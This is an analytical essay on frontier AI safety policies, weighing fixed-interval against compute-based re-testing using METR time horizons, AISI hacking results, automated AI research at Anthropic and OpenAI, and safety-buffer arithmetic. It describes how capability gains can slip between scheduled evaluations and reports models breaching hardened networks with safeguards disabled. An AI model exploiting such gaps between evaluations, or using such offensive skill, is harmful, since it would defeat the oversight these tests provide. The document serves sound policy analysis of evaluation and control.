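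METR's time horizon is closer to one concern of the safety policies, because it measures the length of software task an AI system can complete without help. Length means the time a human expert would need, and the standard version uses the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In six months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.2 at the newer rate and 1.7 at the older one. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, which would make a six-month interval more cautious than it is now.

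The measured rate depends on the tasks and on how reliable the model has to be. When METR (2026) replaced part of its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* compares Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks apart. The length of task they complete half the time rose from 4.9 hours to 12, but the length they complete 80% of the time rose only from 49 minutes to 70. The 12-hour figure could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. The 50% length matters more for an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the 80% length for a company that lets AI systems do research with little supervision.

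The fastest change was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games. ARC Prize's best verified score under like-for-like conditions was 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September. The benchmark was new in March, so there is no earlier half-year to show whether progress sped up. Scores also tend to stay near zero while a test is far too hard and then rise quickly, even if the underlying ability improves steadily. The games do not test anything dangerous, but a dangerous task could follow the same pattern and go from almost impossible to mostly solved between two scheduled tests.

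Forecasts are also unreliable over such periods. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all their tasks, but the model seems to be years ahead of the trend. Anthropic's staff had to make similar forecasts with less data to judge how much headroom a model needed.

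The most direct evidence on dangerous abilities comes from cybersecurity. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. AISI also estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat that trend.

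By December 2026, AISI had tested models on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Unlike the network that Mythos Preview attacked in April, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

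OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. A company that re-tested only every six months could have gone from the first model to the second without a test falling due. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI called the progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down.

The result is limited because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. These limits matter less when comparing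 the three models, because all three faced the same network.

### What the calendar catches and what it misses

The main advantage of a calendar rule is that it requires a test even when a developer has miscounted its progress, for example by using FLOP to measure gains from reasoning post-training. Under a six-month rule, a new technique can go untested for at most six months plus the time testing takes, provided the testers use it in the next round. If they repeat the earlier test with the same scaffold, they will get roughly the same result.

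The main disadvantage is that the interval stays the same when research speeds up. If research produced two years of post-training gains in one, the gains between six-monthly tests would be a factor of 3 instead of 1.7. A company could notice the change and test early, but the rule would not require it.

Anthropic's fourfold step in effective compute would have made up for some of this, but only where the faster progress was in pre-training.

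### An interval that follows the pace

A developer could shorten the interval as measured progress speeds up, so that each interval covers about the same amount of progress. If it had chosen six months when AISI estimated that cyber task length doubled every 8 months, the interval would have shrunk to three and a half months when the estimate fell to 4.7 months. If the doubling time then halved, the interval would be less than two months, and a full assessment of the kind Anthropic planned would take one month of that.

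So even the first adjustment would have brought the company almost back to the three-month schedule that Anthropic gave up as too rushed. To test well at that speed, testers would need to prepare their tests in advance and automate most of the work. AISI has released a tool that saves computation by stopping repeated runs of an automated test once the estimate is precise enough. Such a tool does not shorten trials in which people have to learn and carry out laboratory work.

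Testers would also need tests that current models cannot pass. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, so the suite could no longer show how fast models were improving. METR has the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that it must now build much longer ones. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If each new test took that long, a developer testing every three and a half months would have to start building each one before it had the results of the previous one.

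The pace estimate also has to be current. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organization may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all, because METR's capacity is limited. When Metavert read the page on October 6, 2026, its last logged update was five months old. A company can measure its own models sooner, but any estimate of pace describes the recent past. If the pace doubles just after a test, an interval based on the earlier pace will be twice as long as it should be.

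Measurement errors would also change the interval. METR's new task set would have cut a six-month interval to less than five months without any change in the models. A company could limit the effect of such errors by making six months the maximum, so that the measured pace could only shorten the interval. An overestimate of the pace would then cause an unnecessary round of testing, and an underestimate would never make the interval longer than it is under the fixed rule.

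Anthropic's current policy already requires it to judge the pace of progress, because one of its thresholds is a doubling of that pace. Anthropic compares the current pace partly with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. A baseline that long is less sensitive to a single unusual release. But Anthropic has not tied the timing of its Risk Reports to this comparison.

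## What automated AI research would improve first

The third premise of the argument against fixed intervals is that automated research would mostly yield gains that effective compute misses, such as better post-training and scaffolds. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both measured how much AI systems contribute to their own research, and the figures support part of this premise. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) expresses confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But Anthropic has not disclosed which kinds of improvement were responsible. At OpenAI, AI agents are least reliable at some of the work whose results effective compute captures worst.

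### Five kinds of research output

Algorithmic progress driven mainly by AI systems had barely begun at Anthropic by October 2026. The company's staff told METR that AI systems mostly assisted human researchers rather than contributing on their own. The practical question is therefore which improvements AI systems help with now and which they would make if they took over the research.

A research team can improve a model, or how it is used, in at least five ways. Effective compute (training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A) reflects each one differently.

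| Research output | What improves | Effect on effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training recipe | The model needs fewer operations for the same performance | A rises, once the developer has measured it |
| Faster training code | The chips get through the same operations in less time | None, unless the developer uses the saved time for a larger run, which raises C |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and data | The model gains more from post-training | C rises slightly; A rises only if the definition includes post-training |
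| Scaffold | The same model can do more | None |
| Inference efficiency | The same model costs less to run | None, unless the developer spends the savings on training |

Faster training code raises effective compute only if the developer uses the speedup to run more operations. Suppose a rewrite raises the share of a cluster's capacity that does useful work from 30% to 45%. If the developer still trains for 90 days, the run performs 1.5 times as many operations, and effective compute rises by the same factor. If the developer stops after 60 days, when the run has performed as many operations as the old code did in 90, effective compute doesn't change, but the developer can start its next model a month earlier.

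Improving inference efficiency has a similar hidden effect, because it lets users apply more computation to each task and lets the developer run more research agents on the same chips.

Automated research may start with the improvements that effective-compute estimates capture least, because AI systems improve fastest when they can try something, get a score and try again. Timing a piece of code takes minutes, and testing a scaffold requires only a trained model and a benchmark. Testing a pre-training recipe requires a series of training runs, and some of the best recipes show their full advantage only at large scale.

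### How much AI systems have sped up code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, its best model made the code run about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic set, ran and scored the test without an outside check.

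A 52-fold speedup reflects the starting code as much as the model. A good programmer can find large savings in slow code, but experts have already spent years improving the code that a company uses for its biggest training runs. The task shows that the models became much better at this kind of work within a year, but not that Anthropic can now train its own models anything like 52 times faster.

The results of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, give an idea of what improvements remain to be found in production code. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write variants of a program, scores each one automatically, and starts the next round from the best. It made one matrix operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. It sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. It also found a better way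 to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

None of these changes would have raised effective compute unless Google used the savings for larger runs. Even then, a developer would need about 140 compounding savings of 1% to reach a fourfold increase. Only Google could measure these gains, but outsiders can check a different AlphaEvolve result, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49, because Google DeepMind published the procedure.

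AlphaEvolve fits the expectation that AI systems will first improve things that are easy to score, and its effect on training was small. It is old evidence for this field, and the agents companies use now are much more capable.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

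In November, OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that its agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own estimates about its own staff's work. The company warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may not reflect better models.

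Agents' success rates differ greatly by type of work. They succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of those to launch them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models, and 25% for writing code to run models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

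The performance of OpenAI's agents fits poorly with the third premise. They most often fail without help on reinforcement-learning environments and inference code, two of the outputs that effective compute measures worst. The agents do best at support work, such as watching a run for problems, which speeds up every kind of research.

OpenAI's interviews about where ideas came from are consistent with this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pre-training researchers attributed all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers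 in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named for both models to people.

Pre-training, which effective compute was designed to measure, was the only area where an AI system contributed to the central ideas. A handful of interviews can't establish this conclusively, and staff may misremember who thought of what. Agents that need help can also be useful, since a researcher who corrects their half-finished environments may still produce many more environments than before.

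OpenAI's agents are working far longer, but overall progress appears only modestly faster. Agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day in May to 5.7 such days in mid-October. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since August 2025 has averaged 16.4 points a year, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and the versions of the index differ, and work that agents did in October can only affect models released later.

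OpenAI had already written in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August as use of Codex grew, but OpenAI's computing capacity also grew substantially, so nobody can tell from these data how many of the extra experiments the agents made possible.

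In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. He calculates that the length of task agents complete with 80% reliability in real research is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts had predicted.

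Naam's choice of an 80% success threshold makes the agents look weaker, since the same agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours. A researcher who checks every result can use an agent that fails half the time, but a company can't leave such an agent to run its research alone. His reading is therefore good evidence that AI systems aren't about to replace researchers, but weaker evidence that they aren't already speeding researchers up.

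### Anthropic's pace and METR's check

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. These figures come from Anthropic's "research automation index", which uses ratings by Claude models and so depends partly on the judgement of the systems it measures. Anthropic also reported that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

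METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence about the model.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys. The data included Anthropic's records of efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, use of computing capacity, inference and data. Anthropic therefore already tracks most of the outputs in the table above separately.

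METR's main result is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

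Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if they include models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to the use of AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, Anthropic employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI.

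METR's finding about training compute is the strongest published support so far for the premise that algorithmic progress will dominate. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still only triples, as in a normal year, the remaining 27-fold gain has to come from elsewhere. On a log scale, training compute's share of progress falls from a half to a quarter. A re-testing rule based on FLOP would capture only the threefold growth in training compute.

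A rule based on effective compute would also count the rest if all of it came from better pre-training recipes. If it came from post-training, Anthropic's old fourfold rule would not have counted it. METR's researchers probably know roughly how the gains divide, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He wrote that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check.

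METR and Anthropic did not use effective compute as the headline measure of the speedup. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked forecasters whether effective compute might grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. A year later, when METR had internal data, it took its headline figure from an index of benchmark scores.

### Other explanations for the speedup

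A company's rate of progress can double without AI systems doing the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an online thread updated in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Because each company sped up once, by about the same factor, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

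This would explain the timing, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since then. METR also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's gain on public benchmarks to catching up with the leaders. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speedup. Their result need not contradict METR's, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster.

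These explanations weaken the claim that AI systems caused the speedup, but not the claim that effective compute would measure it poorly. If reinforcement learning was the cause, people may have found the gain, but a count of training FLOP still mostly misses it because it comes from post-training.

### Whether research can speed up without more chips

AI-driven algorithmic progress would matter most if AI systems could keep improving algorithms quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this is possible once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. Doubling the software's efficiency would then let the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, who would improve the software further.

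Whether this loop speeds up depends on a quantity Eth and Davidson call *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. New ideas get harder to find, which lowers *r*. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. With an *r* of 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes about 35% longer, and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson judged from past research that *r* could well be above 1.

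The main objection is that AI research consists largely of experiments, and experiments need chips. A million artificial researchers with one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. Defenders answer that researchers with unlimited time can design better, smaller experiments, and that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments.

Economists express this disagreement as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research output, R, from labour, L, and experiment compute, K, is:

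R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here a is the weight on labour. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, output reaches a ceiling however much labour the company adds. The table shows how much research output grows when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two have equal weight.

| σ | Labour grows 4 times | Labour grows 100 times | Labour grows without limit |
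|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 times | 35 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No growth | No growth | No growth |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used total research compute, σ was about 2.58, so labour could replace compute. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, σ was about −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, so the natural reading is zero, which means that labour can't replace compute at all.

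Four companies over eleven years give little data for such an estimate, and both versions are defensible. Which is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The evidence that several of the largest past innovations helped much more at scale favours the pessimistic version. But researchers may get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, possibly with help from AI systems.

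Current data can't settle the question either. Research output in the first column of the table differs little between a σ of 2.58 and a σ of 0.5, while in the second it differs almost eighteenfold. A doubling of Anthropic's pace, with people still doing much of the work, is therefore compatible with either a coming explosion in research output or a nearby ceiling on it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research essay, guesses that making staff four times faster at everything would speed up progress 1.75 times, which lies between the results for a σ of 0.5 and 1. The essay considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having so large an effect.

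OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Staff evidently think agents can make up for some loss of compute, but they were answering a hypothetical question about modest changes.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence of serious limits from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as it learned more details, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

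Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, which rules out rapid improvement from software alone. In their model, the growth of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. If this pessimistic view is right, re-testing rules are easier to design, because a developer that counts operations will have a fair idea of how fast its models are improving. Training FLOP alone would still be a poor measure, because the compute that matters most in this model includes research as well as the final run.

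A shortage of compute would also lead researchers to start with improvements that take little compute to test, such as scaffolds, prompts and faster code. Effective compute doesn't capture most of these gains. So the total gain between tests might be smaller, but the developer would miss a larger share of it.

### What Anthropic determined in November 2026

In mid-November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with an AI system, compares three versions of the documents Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator before selling its shares to the public. An early version warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold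 for automated research. On November 10, the company stated that it had met the threshold.

The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its research staff, or if the pace of progress doubles, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic relied on the second criterion and did not claim to have met the first. The policy applies whether Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one, and Anthropic made its determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in its current models. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concludes that this model has not met the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain.

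METR had already come close to the same conclusion about existing models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

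The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic does not have to settle it because it decided to act on a forecast, and the filings give a good reason for that decision. On November 2, the company acknowledged that it had in the past failed to recognise an acceleration until after it had happened. It wrote that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", because a benchmark score reflects research done months before.

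The measures that Zinner lists for a company at this threshold concern security and oversight, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. They do not include more frequent tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. In the same month, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legal speed limits on self-improving AI.

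Anthropic has not said which future models it expects to bring the faster progress, how much faster it will be, or when it will begin. Outside testers therefore can't use the determination to work out how soon the next evaluation should be.

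## Safety buffers and how much progress fits between two tests

The fourth premise of the argument against fixed intervals is that safety buffers are too small to cover the progress that effective compute misses. A safety buffer is the margin between the level at which a test triggers an alarm and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was just large enough for its own testing rule, provided the company measured effective compute correctly and finished testing within about a month, so it left almost no room for gains that the measure missed.

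### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In 2023, Anthropic gave three reasons a company might overshoot a threshold it meant to stay below. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and serious evaluations are slow because they probably require fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give early warning and aimed for a 6x buffer in effective compute, with a test after every 4x increase.

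Suppose a model with an effective compute of 1 only just avoids the alarm. The next test is due at 4 and the danger begins at 6, so effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 after the test is due. Anthropic left this buffer so that it could continue training while it ran the tests.

If a model showed warning signs in a test and the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and study the model. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and other senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

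Anthropic also counted a model as dangerous if the best post-training techniques it knew of at the time could make it so for less than 1% of the total training cost. Good testing should therefore already have accounted for known methods of fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, so the buffer had to cover only methods discovered later.

The company expected to need more caution at higher levels of risk. It suggested it might then test after every 2x increase in effective compute, or widen the buffer to account for how fast post-training techniques were improving.

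### How the number disappeared

Anthropic never established that its tests had a sixfold buffer. In its review of the policy's first year, it said its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought this was acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might later need quantitative predictions.

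Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in October 2024. According to the change log in its current policy, the company still considered a precise buffer an "aspirational goal", but did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine its size. It kept the 4x step, which had been chosen to fit inside the 6x buffer, and relied on informal forecasts of progress instead of a fixed margin.

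In the May 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind planned to design alarms that it was confident would go off before a model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. Its testing interval was the same size, so a model that just avoided the alarm could reach the dangerous level as the next test fell due.

A model could also have gained 5x from pre-training and had eleven weeks of better fine-tuning without meeting either of the rule's two conditions. If post-training enhancements are worth a factor of 3 a year, as Anthropic once informally estimated, the combined gain would be about 6.3x.

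The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), says that the company "may" test more often, or move the alarm, if the rate of progress suggests that its buffer is no longer adequate. This addresses faster progress more directly than Anthropic's 2024 revision did, but it does not commit the company to either step. In an April 2026 update to an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas of risk. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these lead to assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. They act as a buffer measured in abilities, so the distance does not need to be converted into compute.

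### How long the interval and the slack last

If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of g a year, it grows by g^(t/12) in t months. A rule that calls for a test after a step of m therefore gives an interval of

t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months.

In the example in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows 9x in a normal year, with half of that growth on a log scale coming from training compute, and 81x in a year at double the pace. One of the dangerous levels in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was a model that could speed up algorithmic progress threefold. If algorithms normally improve 3x a year, they would then improve 27x, and 3x more training compute would also bring the total to 81x.

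The table applies the formula to three combinations of step and buffer. The results are calculated from the companies' numbers, but the companies did not publish them. The calculation assumes that the developer measures effective compute correctly.

| Step and buffer | Interval at 9x a year | Interval at 81x a year | Slack at 9x a year | Slack at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: 4x step, 6x buffer | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
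| Anthropic's idea for higher risk: 2x step, 6x buffer | 3.8 months | 1.9 months | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: 6x step, 6x buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |

The slack has to cover both the tests and the decision that follows. In its later policy, Anthropic hoped to finish both within about a month. That would use less than half of the 2.2 months of slack at 9x a year, but at 81x a year it would leave only about three days.

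The same formula gives the fastest growth in effective compute that a buffer can cover for a given testing time. With a slack of 1.5x and a month of testing, effective compute can grow by up to 130x a year. With two months of testing, the limit falls to about 11x, barely above the normal pace in Anthropic's example. Testing time therefore matters even without automated research, particularly for trials that involve people and laboratory work.

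Smaller steps leave more slack but require more rounds of testing. If effective compute grows 81x a year, a developer that re-tests at every 2x increase would start a new assessment every 1.9 months. If each assessment takes a month, the developer would spend more than half its time on them.

These averages don't describe progress within a single large training run. Suppose a run lasts 90 days on a fixed number of chips and ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model. If compute accumulates evenly, the run reaches 4x on about day 23 and 6x on about day 34, so the slack lasts 11 days rather than two months. If a test of the day-23 checkpoint took a month and training continued, the model would have passed 9x when the result arrived. A developer whose last model came close to the alarm would have to pause the run during the test or use a much faster test.

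### What happens when the measure misses something

Suppose the developer's estimate grows by g_counted a year while true effective compute grows by g_true. The estimate reaches the step m after 12 × ln(m) / ln(g_counted) months. In that time, true effective compute grows by

m^(ln g_true / ln g_counted).

If the estimate is right, the exponent is 1 and the real growth between tests is m. If the estimate includes only half of the progress, measured in logarithms, the exponent is 2 and the real growth is m squared.

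A developer that counts only FLOP, which grows 3x a year in Anthropic's example, would reach a 4x step after 15 months. In that time, effective compute grows 16x at the normal pace, or 256x at the doubled pace if training compute still grows 3x a year.

The buffer also has to cover growth during the month of testing, which is a factor of 1.2 at the normal pace and 1.44 at the doubled pace. The table shows the smallest buffer that would be enough.

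| What the developer counts | Buffer needed at 9x a year | Buffer needed at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| All effective compute | 4.8x | 5.8x |
| FLOP only | 19x | About 370x |

Anthropic's 6x buffer would have been enough in both cases in the first row but in neither case in the second. In the worst case, a company that counted only FLOP would have passed the dangerous level after 9.8 months at the normal pace and 4.9 months at the doubled pace, long before its next test.

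The second row is an extreme case, because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind proposed counting FLOP alone. But a much smaller error can also exceed the 6x buffer. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the developer estimates 2x, it will count 6x total growth a year instead of 9x. When it measures a 4x increase, the real increase will be about 5.5x, and growth during a month of testing brings the total to 6.6x. To stay inside the buffer, the developer's estimate of algorithmic progress has to be at least about 2.2x a year. Published estimates for the industry differ by more than the gap between 2.2x and 3x, though a company's estimate of its own progress should be more accurate.

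A single discovery can have the same effect. If someone finds an enhancement after the last test and the measure does not count it, the model's total improvement when the next test is due will be 4x multiplied by the value of the enhancement. An enhancement worth more than 1.5x takes the total past 6x. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth well over 1.5x on some benchmark, though not necessarily on dangerous tasks.

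### A bad measure or a bad rule

In these examples, a rule based on correctly measured effective compute adjusts to faster progress without revision. When the pace doubles, the interval between tests halves from 7.6 months to 3.8, and progress between two tests stays at 4x. The buffer needed rises only from 4.8x to 5.8x, because more progress happens during the month of testing.

Anthropic described its original design as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". In principle, this is a sensible way to handle accelerating research, because fast AI-driven progress alone would not make the rule fail.

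AI-driven algorithmic progress could make the safety buffer fail in two other ways. The share of progress that the developer fails to count could grow, so that each counted step comes with more uncounted improvement. Or progress could become so fast that, even with a correct measure, there is less time between the alarm and the danger than a test takes. Better measurement or a wider buffer would help with the first problem, and faster tests or a pause in training during each test would help with the second.

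A pause stops the growth of training compute, but people outside the company can keep building scaffolds for a model that it has already released. The company's own staff can also keep improving the tools around the model unless the pause covers that work. If much of the progress comes from these sources, pausing the next training run will not hold the model at its tested level.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speedup gives the doubled pace some empirical support. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the gain its old measure would have missed, so the arithmetic supports the fourth premise only if the missed part is substantial.

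### Whether the buffer is larger than it looks

One objection is that capability rises slowly with effective compute, so an overshoot may matter little. Davidson and colleagues used a study of mathematical problems in which 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 percentage points. On that test, a 4x step would add about 5 points and the whole 6x buffer about 7. Even the 16x increase that a FLOP count would leave out at the normal pace would add only about 10.

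This doesn't affect whether a model outgrows its buffer, because the buffer and the growth are in the same unit. It reduces the harm from a small overshoot but makes the buffer much harder to verify. A test with 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points, almost as large as the buffer itself. To reduce the error to 1.5 points, the gap between 4x and 6x, testers would need about 1,100 questions. Few tests of dangerous abilities are that large, especially those that involve people, which may be one reason Anthropic could not confirm that its buffer was 6x.

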